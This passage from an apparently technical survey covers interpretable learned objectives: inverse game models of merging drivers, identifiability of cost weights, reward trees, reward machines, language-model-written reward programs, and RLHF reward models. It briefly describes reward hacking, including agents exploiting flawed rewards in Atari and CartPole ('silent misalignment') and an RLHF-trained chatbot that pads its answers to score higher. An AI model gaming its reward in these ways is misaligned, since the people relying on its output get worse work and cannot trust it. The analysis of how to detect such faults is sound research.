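Either car can go first at a merge, so Geiger and Straehle divide the possible joint movements into regions, such as "red car first" and "yellow car first", chosen so that the shared function has a single best point in each. One network infers the drivers' preferences from their past tracks. Another picks the plausible regions, and a solver then finds the best point in each. If that point lies inside the region rather than on its edge, it is a local equilibrium for the inferred preferences. The guarantee depends on a strong convexity condition, which Diehl and colleagues consider too restrictive for many real roads, such as those with curved lanes.

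### From recorded tracks to weights

Diehl and colleagues dropped the convexity condition and built a larger system. Their main dataset, exiD, consists of drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits. Each sample has four vehicles, at least one of which changes lanes. The system receives a map and 1.8 seconds of the vehicles' positions, and predicts five possible joint futures for the next four seconds.

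An encoder first turns each vehicle's track and each lane into a list of numbers. Attention layers then update each vehicle's list with information about the lanes and the other vehicles.

Smaller networks read these lists and make three predictions for each of the five futures:

- a goal for each vehicle, chosen from 60 candidate points taken mainly from the centrelines of its own and neighbouring lanes
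- the weights of the cost terms, which stay constant over the four seconds
- a starting plan of accelerations and turn rates

Each vehicle has eight cost terms, which penalise distance from the goal, distance from the lane, deviation from the speed limit, speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), turn rate and turn acceleration. Each pair of vehicles also has one term that penalises collisions.

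An optimiser then adjusts all four vehicles' plans together to lower the shared function P. It uses the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which approximates the cost around the current plans, solves a linear system for better plans and moves part of the way towards them. Every step is differentiable, so the researchers can backpropagate through the optimiser into the networks. A final network assigns a probability to each of the five futures.

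The training loss has three parts. The largest is the distance between the recorded movements and the closest of the five predicted futures. The other two are each multiplied by 0.1. One penalises low probabilities for the candidate goals nearest to the vehicles' actual destinations, and the other penalises a low probability for the closest future. The cost function's weights have no target values, so the network learns them only from how closely the resulting paths match the recorded movements.

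### Does the structure help prediction?

Diehl and colleagues compared their system with networks that predict accelerations and turn rates directly, using three encoder designs. The table shows the error in metres at the end of the four seconds, on a stretch of road not used in training. The joint error is calculated from the one future, out of five, that is best for all four vehicles together, while the single-vehicle error can use a different future for each vehicle.

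| Encoder | Joint error, direct network | Joint error, with game | Single-vehicle error, direct network | Single-vehicle error, with game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-LSTM | 2.63 | 2.37 | 1.95 | 1.89 |
| VIBES | 2.47 | 2.40 | 1.71 | 1.99 |
| HiVT-M | 2.57 | 2.48 | 1.90 | 1.97 |

The joint error fell with every encoder, but the single-vehicle error rose with two of them. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, the joint improvement was clear for V-LSTM and within the noise for VIBES. The motorway data leave little room for improvement, since assuming constant velocity already gives an error of 2.87 m. On Waymo's recordings of city driving, the game reduced the joint error of predictions eight seconds ahead by about 13% with both encoders tested, from 8.50 m to 7.35 m and from 8.37 m to 7.26 m. So using people's knowledge of driving need not reduce accuracy and can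 improve it.

That doesn't show that the learned interaction weights are right. In a test with the VIBES encoder, removing the goal terms raised the joint error from 2.40 m to 2.64 m, worse than the direct network. Starting the optimiser from zero controls instead of the predicted plan raised it to 2.47 m, the same as the direct network. Much of the advantage on the motorway therefore seems to come from predicting where each car is heading and roughly how it will get there. No published test removes the interaction term alone, so we can't tell how much it contributes.

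### What the plotted weights show

The evidence that the system is interpretable consists of plots of the predicted weights for selected scenes. One scene has two predicted futures, and a blue car moves in front of a green car only in the first. The green car brakes in that future, and its weight on speed is higher than in the second.

Diehl and colleagues divide each weight by its largest value in the sample, so a reader of the plots can compare the green car's weight on speed between the two futures but cannot compare it with the same car's weight on acceleration. An engineer with access to the model could make the second comparison by recovering the raw weights and squaring them, because the model multiplies each feature by its weight before squaring. Raw weights of 1 on speed error and 2 on acceleration would give the original merging cost's 4 to 1 ratio of acceleration to speed error.

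The green car's weights raise a more serious doubt. Diehl and colleagues attribute its braking to the blue car's lane change, but the weight that rises is the one that penalizes the green car's own speed. Taken literally, the plot means that the green car's driver happens to prefer going slowly in the future where the blue car cuts in.

The form of the interaction term probably encourages this. It represents each vehicle as a circle with a diameter equal to the vehicle's length, and it is zero unless two circles overlap. For two cars in the same lane, the circles overlap only once the bumpers touch. A driver who wants a 20 m gap and one who is happy with 5 m both have an interaction cost of zero, so any difference between them has to show up in their goals, their private weights or the starting plan.

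The starting plan is a further problem because it bypasses the weights. On exiD, the optimiser took only two steps, each covering at most 30% of the way to the solution of its local approximation. If the cost were exactly quadratic, at least 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the distance from the starting plan to the optimum would remain. The predicted path therefore comes partly from the network's starting plan, and the printed weights don't fully account for it. Diehl and colleagues used so few steps for speed, since more steps gave similar accuracy. In left-turn simulations, the optimiser took 20 full steps, so the weights there should explain more of the predicted path. Geiger and Straehle's method solves for the optimum, so its predicted paths follow from the inferred preferences. In Diehl and colleagues' comparison on exiD with the V-LSTM encoder, that method had a joint error of 2.73 m and took 0.44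 seconds per scene, against 2.37 m and 0.12 seconds for their own system.

Comparing two futures is also difficult because the imitation loss adjusts only the future closest to the recording. In the scene with the green car, the loss could have fitted at most one of the two plotted sets of weights to what the drivers did. The other set describes an event that never happened, and the network extrapolated it from other scenes.

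### Weights that change with the scene

Even an exact solver would leave a problem that comes from letting the weights change. Rabbani and colleagues describe a one-step game that is simple enough to show it. Two robots start at position 0 on a line. Robot 1 wants to reach +1 and robot 2 wants to reach −1, and they would like to end up a distance d apart. Robot 1 chooses its velocity v₁ to minimise

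½·[q(v₁ − 1)² + v₁² + w(v₁ − v₂ − d)²]

where q is the weight on reaching the goal and w the weight on the separation. Robot 2's cost is the mirror image. In the published example, d = 0.5, q = 1 and w = 2, and the equilibrium velocities are +1/3 and −1/3.

An analyst who sees only these velocities can conclude that w = 4q − 2, which leaves a line of possible weights. Suppose she then sees the robots carrying wide loads, so that d = 2. The same weights give velocities of +5/6 and −5/6, and the new equation is q + 2w = 5. Only q = 1 and w = 2 satisfy both equations, so the two observations together determine the weights.

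It does so only if the weights are the same in both scenes. If a network can reset them, the robots may have no interest in their separation at all:

| | d = 0.5 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed velocities | ±1/3 | ±5/6 |
| Fixed weights | q = 1, w = 2 | q = 1, w = 2 |
| Weights reset in each scene | q = 0.5, w = 0 | q = 5, w = 0 |

In the last row, the robots ignore each other and weight their goals ten times as heavily when their loads are wide. More scenes do not determine the unknowns, because each scene adds one equation and two new unknowns.

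A real network has less freedom than this because it has to apply one function to every scene, but a simple function is enough here. With w = 0, the rule q = (1 + 2d)/(5 − 2d) reproduces the robots' behaviour exactly for every d from 0 up to 2.5, and a small network could learn a close approximation to that curve. Beyond 2.5, the robots overshoot their goals to keep their distance, which no positive weight on reaching the goal can explain. The informative scenes are therefore those in which the private terms alone could not have produced the behaviour.

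An analyst could also check how agents react to surprises. If robot 2 gets stuck and moves at only −0.5 when d = 2, the robot with w = 2 should speed up from 5/6 to 1, while the robot with w = 0 should not react. This test works only if the network sets the weights using data from before the surprise. Diehl and colleagues' encoder takes 1.8 seconds of movement as input, so an analyst could collect recordings in which one car does something unexpected after that, keep the predicted weights fixed, and check whether they predict the other drivers' reactions.

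The free weights in the robot example are close to the reward log π(a | s), which only restates behaviour. Similarly, a high weight on low speed for a car that slows down describes that car in that scene. To find out why the network produced the weight, an analyst has to examine the encoder. Diehl and colleagues' V-LSTM system has 617,471 learned parameters. The analyst can apply saliency maps and counterfactual inputs to it, for example by removing the blue car and checking whether the green car's weight on speed falls. This is easier than explaining an unrestricted cost network because each output has a name, but it is still post-hoc explanation.

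### A test against known weights

Simulations allow a more direct check, since the researchers know the true weights. In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) give each agent four hand-written cost terms, for distance to the goal, closeness to others, leaving the lane and control effort. A network predicts the weights from the agents' trajectories and, where available, a map. The researchers train it by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, comparing each of 500 expert trajectories with 30 generated alternatives. They then compare the result with a version that estimates the weights without a network.

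When two agents swapped places, the version without the network came closer to the true weights, with an average error of 0.11 against 0.20. The version with the network came closer with four agents, where its error was 1.18 against 3.13, and in a five-car merge, where it was 0.88 against 1.24. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network captures information from the map and relationships between the cost terms.

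The paper's published errors are weak evidence about how well the method recovers weights. The paper defines the error as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which ignores the weights' overall size. For positive weights, this error cannot exceed 1, yet most of the published errors do. Either they were calculated with a different formula or the numbers are wrong. The measure as defined is sensible and would suit other studies of this design, which usually report only how well the paths match.

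### Known physics and the full set of answers

Engineers know much more about how a car moves than about what its driver wants. Diehl and colleagues build in the car's motion as fixed equations that compute position, heading and speed from acceleration and turn rate. Without such equations, a cost network would have to learn from the data that cars don't slide sideways, and it could represent this only as a high cost for sliding sideways. Someone interpreting the network could then mistake a physical limit for the driver's preference.

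Domain knowledge also makes it possible to calculate how much uncertainty remains about the parameters. Karg, Varga and Hohmann (2024), in *Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games*, assume that the dynamics are known, as are the terms that make up each player's cost and value function (the total future cost from each state). Their method first fits each player's rule for choosing actions to the recorded trajectories. It then inserts these rules into the equations that costs and values must satisfy at equilibrium, which lets it solve each player's equations separately as a quadratic problem. The method finds all the cost parameters that reproduce the trajectories, whereas earlier methods of this kind found only one solution.

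A set of answers is more useful than a single one for interpreting the weights. Driver 1 drove 1 m/s over the limit beside a neighbour driving 3 m/s over it, and her set was the line g = 1 − 2w. If the analyst also knows that the driver would not exceed the limit on an empty road, then g is at most 0 and w is at least 0.5. The driver must care about matching her neighbour's speed, although the data don't show how much. If a weight has the same sign throughout the set, the analyst can report that sign with some confidence, even if its size is uncertain.

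The guarantee depends on having the right terms. Karg and colleagues find that an analyst who uses general-purpose approximations such as polynomials has to match the cost terms to the assumed value terms, or the error in the predicted trajectories may be unbounded. An analyst who knows the physics therefore still needs to know what the players might care about.

### Signs and slopes

People often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. Liu and colleagues' network applies the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), to its outputs, which makes every predicted weight positive. Their closeness term falls as the distance to another agent grows, so with a positive weight, moving away from that agent cannot raise this part of the cost.

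An engineer can impose the same kind of rule on a neural cost. If every weight on the paths from an input to the output is zero or positive, and every hidden unit's output rises with its input, then the cost can only rise with that input. If the input is the negative of the gap, the cost can only fall as the gap widens. This rules out a cost that rises again at wide gaps, where there are few recordings. In a travel model, it would rule out networks that predict more driving as driving gets more expensive, as one network in Wang and colleagues' study did.

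A constraint on slopes also excludes some potential shaping. At a constant 10 m gap, an extra metre of gap lowers the merging cost by 0.4, and a potential of 10 per metre changed this to 0.9. The constraint allows both slopes because both have the required sign. It rules out a potential of −10 per metre, with which an extra metre would raise the cost by 0.1. The constraint therefore leaves fewer candidates and gives the right direction, but it still doesn't provide a reliable exchange rate.

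She also can't treat the direction as a finding, because she built it into the model. If a driver wants to get close to other cars, like Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver, and she allows only positive costs for closeness, she will get a weight near zero and attribute his behaviour to something else. To check for this, she can fit the model with and without the constraint and see whether the constraint makes predictions of new behaviour noticeably worse.

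### Games with a single equilibrium

"Monotone" has another meaning in game theory, where it describes the game as a whole and not the effect of one input. Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026), in *Learning Parametric Monotone Games*, collect the slope of each player's cost with respect to her own action into a list F(x), and require that

(x − y)·(F(x) − F(y)) ≥ μ·‖x − y‖²

for any two sets of actions x and y. If μ is greater than 0, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and standard algorithms can find it efficiently. This condition does for games what convexity does for a single agent's optimisation.

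Penalising violations during training makes a learned game more likely to be monotone but guarantees nothing away from the sampled points. So Bemporad and Tatarenko also give a form of cost that is monotone whatever the data:

Jᵢ = Ψ(x) + sum over the other players j of xᵢ·Sᵢⱼ·xⱼ + rᵢ·xᵢ + a term that depends only on the others

Ψ is a convex function shared by all players, and the coupling numbers satisfy Sᵢⱼ = −Sⱼᵢ, so whatever one player gains from the coupling, the other loses. Neural networks can compute Ψ and set the other coefficients from a description of the situation. When S = 0, the model is a potential game. With the coupling, it can also represent some unequal relationships, such as one where driver 1 has w = 0.5 and her neighbour ignores her.

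This guarantee is more useful for solving the game than for interpreting it. For those two drivers, Ψ contains the term −0.5·x₁x₂, which both costs share, and S₂₁ = +0.5 cancels it in driver 2's cost. The original formula represented driver 2's indifference to his neighbour as v = 0, but this one represents it as two numbers in different parts of the model that add up to zero. A reader who looked only at Ψ would think that driver 2 cared about his neighbour.

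A unique equilibrium may also be wrong for the situation. At a narrow merge where either car could go first, a strongly monotone game predicts only one outcome for each description of the scene. Bemporad and Tatarenko look for the monotone game that best fits the real one, without assuming that the real game is monotone. This is reasonable for a controller that needs one dependable answer quickly, but it leaves out the possibility that either driver could go first, which matters for explaining their behaviour.

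### A readable part and a neural remainder

Hand-written terms may miss something important, however well a network chooses their weights. In 2020, Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi proposed a way round this for models of travel choice. They split the utility of each option into a linear part, which people specify, and a remainder computed by a neural network:

utility = −a·(travel time) − b·(cost) + R(other variables)

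The ratio a/b is the value of time, as in an ordinary logit model. If a is 0.1 per minute and b is 0.3 per dollar, that value is $20 an hour. The remainder R can capture complicated effects of, say, age and trip purpose without anyone having to specify them.

The researchers kept the inputs of the two parts separate because b would otherwise lose its meaning. If R also received the cost, the network could add 0.3·(cost) to R while b rose from 0.3 to 0.6. Every utility would stay the same, but the value of time would fall to $10 an hour. Any other value of b would fit equally well with a suitable R, so the coefficient would depend on how training happened to split the effect of cost between b and R.

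Giving R different inputs from the linear part stops it from copying a linear term exactly, but it can still learn a close substitute. If R receives the length of the trip, and nearly all trips take two minutes per kilometre, then −0.2·(distance) in R has nearly the same effect as −0.1·(travel time) in the linear part. The coefficient a could shrink towards zero, and travellers would appear not to mind long journeys. The solo policy in Sun and Murphey's model of interacting agents carried a similar risk, because it could learn the detours that the interaction loss was meant to explain. A neural remainder is more prone to this than an extra linear term, because it can combine several inputs into a substitute that nobody thought to check for.

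Penalising the size of R pushes effects back into the readable part, including some that may not belong there. If people dislike long trips for reasons other than time, such as being far from home, a heavy penalty on R means the travel-time coefficient will include the effect of those reasons too.

Unlike weights that a network predicts, a and b in the additive form apply to everyone in the data, so a second observation still constrains them. R can make driving more attractive to older travellers, but it cannot change how much they mind an extra dollar. If richer travellers mind costs less, b can therefore only be a kind of average. Letting a network set b from income would allow for the difference, but it would also bring back some of the freedom that made the robots' weights ambiguous.

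A planner can test how much of the linear terms' effect the remainder R has absorbed by adding R's inputs one at a time and watching the coefficients. Suppose the value of time drops from $20 to $12 an hour when trip length enters R. The linear model may have attributed other drawbacks of long trips to travel time, or R may have absorbed part of the real effect of time. To tell which, she needs trips of the same length that take different times, such as the same commute inside and outside rush hour.

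## Can the objective be learned as a tree, a formula or a program?

Hand-written cost terms remain interpretable, but someone has to know beforehand which terms matter. An algorithm can choose the terms instead, and the result stays readable if the analyst restricts it to a form such as a tree of yes-or-no questions or a short program. The agent then trains directly on this readable reward, whereas a surrogate tree only approximates the neural network that supplies the reward.

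### Growing a tree from comparisons

A reward tree for the merging driver might first test whether the gap is under 8 m. If it is, the reward is −5. If not, the reward is −3 when acceleration exceeds 2 m/s² and 0 otherwise. The tree has three leaves, and all situations that reach the same leaf get the same reward.

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, grew such trees from comparisons of trajectories. Fitting a whole tree at once is computationally intractable, so they worked in stages. They first chose total scores for the trajectories that fitted the comparisons as well as possible. They then spread each score evenly over the trajectory's time steps and set each leaf's reward to the average over the steps that fell into it.

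Suppose two recorded merges each last ten steps and score −2 and −12, or −0.2 and −1.2 per step. The gap is under 8 m for one step of the first merge and five steps of the second. The leaf for short gaps gets (1 × −0.2 + 5 × −1.2)/6, or about −1.03. The leaf for longer gaps gets (9 × −0.2 + 5 × −1.2)/14, or about −0.56.

The algorithm grows the tree by trying every possible question at every leaf, keeping the one that most reduces the variation within leaves, and repeating this until the tree reaches a size limit. It then removes questions one at a time and picks the tree with the lowest sum of prediction error and a penalty per leaf.

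A drawback of spreading the score evenly is that whatever accompanies success gets some of the credit. In the example, the longer gaps get part of the blame for the second merge just because they occurred in it.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks, using about 600 comparisons per task, which take a person roughly an hour. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, agents trained on the trees matched agents trained on the true reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in the others. With comparisons from 62 people, the method worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum but failed in the other two.

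In one failure, a car that had to drive to a randomly placed goal sometimes drove straight ahead even though the goal was behind it. The cause was visible in the tree. Its first two questions rewarded being close to the goal, as intended, but the others penalised leaving a narrow corridor in front of the starting point and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and most recorded successes had the goal on that side, so successful cars had mostly stayed in the corridor. A reader who knows the task can see that the objective shouldn't include a penalty for leaving the corridor.

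In the landing task, one person compared trajectories while the agent was training. The first tree gave a high reward for being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, which gave the person time to react to the crashes. The new tree penalised descending faster than a certain speed, and the agent landed softly.

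### Twenty leaves for an aircraft

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, compared reward trees with neural rewards on three simulated aircraft tasks. For each reward, a program judged 1,000 pairs of trajectories from a set of 200. The table shows the median loss in return, over ten repeats, when an agent used the learned reward instead of the true one. A loss of 0 means the agent did as well as with the true reward, and a loss of 1 means it did no better than a random policy.

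| Task | Neural reward | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Joining another aircraft in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chasing a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approaching a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees, which had about 20 leaves, did worst in the formation task, where the true reward was a simple linear function. A tree has to approximate a slope with steps, so a linear term that needs eight steps takes eight leaves. Because a tree can't add terms together, it needs a leaf for each combination of steps. Three such terms can therefore take 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 leaves, whereas a linear cost needs three weights. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the true reward becomes more complicated, but say this needs more experiments.

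The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. It had learned the true reward's sharp penalty for flying below an altitude of 50. It had not learned that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, since the smallest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3. It also used several features that the true reward did not.

The researchers could trace each leaf's value back to the comparisons behind it. One leaf gave too high a reward for being far from the other aircraft, and its value came from a single time step in an otherwise good trajectory. For the low-altitude leaf, they found 49 comparisons between a trajectory that entered it and one that entered the neighbouring leaf instead, and the second was preferred every time. No such list exists for a parameter in a neural network, because every comparison affects every parameter.

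Bewley and colleagues chose aircraft because pilots' preferences are hard to write down, but they used a program as the judge instead of pilots. A follow-up, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), did the same. The program's preferences came from a formula over named features, so a tree can probably capture them more easily than a pilot's.

### Soft questions for images

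Questions about single inputs are of little use for images, where one pixel means nothing by itself. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used trees whose questions take in the whole image and have answers between yes and no. Each question, or node, sends an input x to the left with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(w·x + b)))

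where w and b are learned and β sets how sharp the question is. The reward is the average of the leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. A small change in w changes this average only slightly, so backpropagation can train the whole tree on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

For example, suppose one node sends the merging driver's state to the left leaf with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap − 8)), with the gap in metres, and the left and right leaves hold rewards of −5 and 0. At a gap of 7 m the probability is 0.73, so the soft reward is about −3.7. At 9 m it is about −1.3. To trace the reward to a single leaf, the analyst follows only the most likely path. This gives the tree's hard reward, which is −5 at 7 m and 0 at 9 m.

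Kalra and Brown explain each node with pictures. For simple images, they switch each pixel on and off and plot how much the node's probability changes. For video games, they sort recorded frames by the probability of going left and look at those with the highest and lowest probabilities.

Kalra and Brown first tried the method in grids where every square showed a handwritten digit, whose value was the reward. With the digits 0 to 3, a tree with three nodes was enough, and its pictures were easy to understand. One node separated ones from twos by the vertical stroke of the 1. With all ten digits, the tree had 15 nodes, and they found it hard to interpret. The table shows the return of policies trained on each reward, as a percentage of the best possible return.

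| Grid | Neural reward | Tree, soft reward | Tree, hard reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 3 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 97.7% | 97.3% | 92.9% |

In two Atari games, each node was a small convolutional network, and the trees fell further behind. Kalra and Brown trained ten policies on each reward and report the average of the middle half of the results. In Breakout, policies trained on the neural reward scored 48.9, compared with 29.3 for the best soft tree and 16.6 for the best hard tree. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the scores were 254.9, 94.9 and 64.1. Kalra and Brown suspect that the reward from the hard tree, the version a person can trace, changes too rarely to guide training.

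### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

In the standard CartPole task, a cart has to balance a pole. The true reward was 1 while the pole was within 12° of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the track's centre. Kalra and Brown trained a three-node tree on comparisons of random behaviour, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The tree learned limits for the pole's angle but no clear limit for the cart's position.

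Training a policy did not reveal that the hard tree lacked a limit on the cart's position. Policies trained on the tree earned the maximum of 200, because the usual task only requires keeping the pole upright near the centre. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted range, they earned only 7.7, compared with 172 for policies trained on the true reward. A neural reward had the same weakness, and policies trained on it earned 20.7. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" and point out that they could see it in the tree before training any policy. But the reward had only two inputs, so an analyst could also have seen the missing limit by plotting the neural reward as a heatmap.

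The Atari games make a better case for trees, because nobody can plot a reward over thousands of pixels. In Breakout, the sorted frames indicated that the tree rewarded having many bricks missing rather than hitting a brick. An agent maximizing this reward will still hit bricks, so its play looks right. But clearing the wall brings up a new one, so a very good player might earn more of this reward by leaving the last brick standing.

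In Beam Rider, one node gave a reward of 1 to frames where a shot was about to hit an enemy ship, but 0 to frames with the yellow flash of a hit. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently did not distinguish the two flashes. This time the behaviour was also bad, as the agents moved to one side of the screen, avoided being hit and never fired. Agents trained on the neural reward did the same, but with the network, Kalra and Brown could diagnose the fault only after training a policy.

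They knew how both games award points, which made the faults easier to recognise. The frames at the two ends of a ranking also differ in many ways, so a person has to guess which difference the node responds to, much as with a saliency map.

### Rewards that depend on the past

A tree whose only input is the present situation cannot express a rule such as "signal before changing lanes", because whether a lane change is right depends on what the driver did earlier. A reward machine can express this rule because it keeps track of earlier events through a few internal states. Events move it from one state to another and produce rewards. In this example, switching on the indicator moves the machine from "not signalled" to "signalled". Crossing the line gives a reward of −10 in the first state and 0 in the second.

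Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, describe a robot that must visit one office, then another, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Entering the second office earns nothing unless the robot has already been to the first. A person can read the task from a diagram of the reward machine, which has one circle per stage.

Ordinary reward machines, which Icarte and colleagues introduced, respond to labels such as "in the first office", and someone has to write the function that produces them. Krug and Neider replace the labels with formulas about the raw state, such as 2 ≤ x < 3. Their algorithm also learns the machine, starting from one with a single internal state. As the agent trains, the algorithm compares the machine's rewards with the environment's and saves any trajectory where they differ as a counterexample. A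 constraint solver then looks for the machine with the fewest states that reproduces the rewards in all the counterexamples, and for the numbers in its formulas. Krug and Neider report that their methods do as well as existing ones for reward machines, without labels.

This problem differs from inverse reinforcement learning because the environment supplies the reward at every step and only the rule behind it is unknown. An analyst might try the algorithm on the outputs of a neural reward, but it requires a rule that matches them exactly. If the network gave 0.98 and 1.01 for the same event, the solver would have to treat it as two different events.

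### Rewards written by a language model

A program can express everything that a tree or a reward machine can, but gradient descent can't search through programs. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write and revise them instead. The method goes through three phases:

1. The language model receives some expert trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions in Python.
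2. An evolutionary search improves them. It scores each program by how well it separates expert states from others, using the classifier from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It picks programs at random, favouring those with high scores, and gives the language model their code along with states they scored wrongly. The model writes corrected versions, and the search keeps the best of the old and new programs.
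3. An agent trains on the best program. Its trajectories join the non-expert examples, so that the next round of search can correct any loophole the agent found. Sapora and colleagues used this phase only for the robots below.

The first tests of GRACE used four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The baselines with neural rewards were adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and GAIL, a related imitation method, and each had 200 expert trajectories. The table gives average returns over five runs, measured with the true reward.

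| Robot | Trained on true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 6521 | 6512 |

The programs did about as well as the neural rewards on Hopper and Walker and somewhat better on Ant. They did worse on Humanoid, whose state is a much longer list of numbers. Sapora and colleagues think the language model had trouble reasoning about so many numbers written out as text. Finding each reward took about 2,000 calls to the model.

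BabyAI is a set of grid tasks with instructions such as "go to the red ball". A single GRACE program for all the tasks led to a success rate of 92%, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL. GRACE used 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. But the comparison favours GRACE, because its programs received a table of each square's object and colour, while GAIL's reward network received images. A network given the same table might have done much better.

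The language models may also have seen BabyAI's code in training, so Sapora and colleagues designed three new tasks. In two of them, agents failed almost every time whether they were trained on GRACE's reward or the true one, so the results are little help in judging GRACE's rewards. In the third, the agent had to find a key and open the door of the same colour. Agents succeeded 35% of the time when trained on GRACE's reward and 79% when trained on the true reward. Yet Sapora and colleagues report that in every BabyAI task the programs ranked all the expert states above the others. As with Tien and colleagues' robot arms, a reward that fits recorded data can still produce a poor policy.

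The third test used 28 expert recordings of people setting timers and using the stopwatch in the Clock app on Android phones, and about 800 negative recordings from other apps, such as Calculator. The programs separated the two sets perfectly. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the programs in AndroidWorld, a phone simulator, and reported the success rate as a learning curve averaged over three tasks, without a table of final results.

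The published program for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 for typing the first digits correctly, and 100 when the whole time matches the request. A program could have separated most of these recordings just by checking whether the Clock app was open. Much of the extra detail probably comes from the language model's earlier training. This helps when there are few recordings, but it means the program partly reflects the model's assumptions about what people want, and a reader can't tell which parts the recordings support.

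### Reading the code instead of the comments

Code can make a fault obvious. One of the intermediate BabyAI programs gave the full reward of 100 whenever the target object was nowhere in the grid, with a comment explaining that the agent must have picked it up. The rule took up two lines and was removed in a later version. Michaud and colleagues' network had learned almost the same rule, but they needed invented scenes to find it.

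A reader can also check a reward for loopholes. The later version gives 100 when the agent faces the target, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target in squares. An agent that stood next to the target without facing it would get 0.5 per step, or at most 50 in an episode of 100 steps, so facing the target is always better. The term 1/(1 + d) is there to guide training, so it isn't evidence that the expert liked being near the target. When agents failed to learn from a program, Sapora and colleagues asked the language model to add terms that rise steadily along the expert's trajectories.

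But comments and names can mislead. The published reward for Hopper is in effect a formula, a sum of simple terms, and one comment describes a strong bonus for negative values of the first input, x. The code adds 2·min(0, x), which is a penalty when x is negative. A later line subtracts another 0.5 for each unit below zero:

| Value of x | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|
| −1 | −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 |
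| 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −2 |

The code therefore assigns a higher cost to negative values than to positive ones, the opposite of what the comment suggests. It also refers to its inputs only by number, so a reader has to look up what they measure.

Longer programs have more room for such mistakes. The timer reward has about 220 lines, and its longest function, at about 60 lines, extracts the time from a text description of the screen. One pattern in that function matches a number of minutes followed by a number of seconds and ignores any hours. If a screen showed "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds", the function would read it as five minutes and give the full reward when the user had asked for a five-minute timer. A programmer can find this mistake by reading the code carefully, but not from the function's name and description.

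Omissions are as hard to notice in code as in a linear cost. For a task that involved opening two doors in a given order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. Every line of such a program can be correct, so the reader has to remember that order matters and notice that no line checks it. A reward machine at least has states and transitions that can represent the order.

### How far readability scales

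The readable rewards performed about as well as neural ones mainly when their inputs were a modest number of named quantities, such as an aircraft's altitude or the contents of a grid square. They did worse on Atari, where the inputs were pixels, and on Humanoid, where the state had many variables.

How easily a tree can be interpreted depends more on what its questions test than on how many there are. Bewley and colleagues could explain 17 leaves because each question compared one named quantity with a threshold, whereas Kalra and Brown had trouble with 16 leaves because each question was a pattern of weights over hundreds of pixels. In Atari, where every node is a network, even a three-node tree contains three small black boxes. Each extra level makes this worse by doubling the number of leaves.

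Programs grow more slowly because they can define a function once and use it many times. In the BabyAI experiment with one reward for all tasks, the language model added few new functions after about ten generations and mostly reused existing ones. Reuse leaves less code to read, but a mistake in a shared function affects every task that uses it. None of these studies tested whether anyone other than the researchers could find a fault by reading the rewards.

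Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that code is poorly suited to raw images. For a task like "navigate to the cat", they propose letting the program call a trained object detector, or leaving one part of the reward to a small network. They have not tested either idea. The main rule could then be a single readable line that gives a reward when the detector finds a cat nearby. But if the detector also responds to furry cushions, the agent may stop beside one instead, and a reader could not foresee this from the line alone.

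The analyst would then have to inspect a network again, but the question would be easier. She can measure how often a cat detector is wrong by testing it on photographs that people have labelled, including some of cushions. She has no such labels for a network that computes the whole reward, because people can say whether a picture contains a cat much more reliably than they can put a number on what a situation is worth.

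## What do these methods show about language models?

Learned reward functions are central to training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model is fitted to people's comparisons of answers, and a training algorithm then adjusts a language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a final layer that outputs one number instead of predicting the next word.

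What a chatbot has learned to value may refer to the reward model used to train it, a reward that an analyst infers from its answers, or whatever the chatbot represents internally as it writes. These can differ, so evidence about one isn't enough to establish the others.

RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the baseline model that training started from. If training found the best possible policy, then for each prompt

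probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward/β)

Suppose the baseline is equally likely to give a brief answer or a padded one with the same content. If the reward model scores the padded answer 0.1 higher and β is 0.1, the trained model pads its answer 73% of the time.

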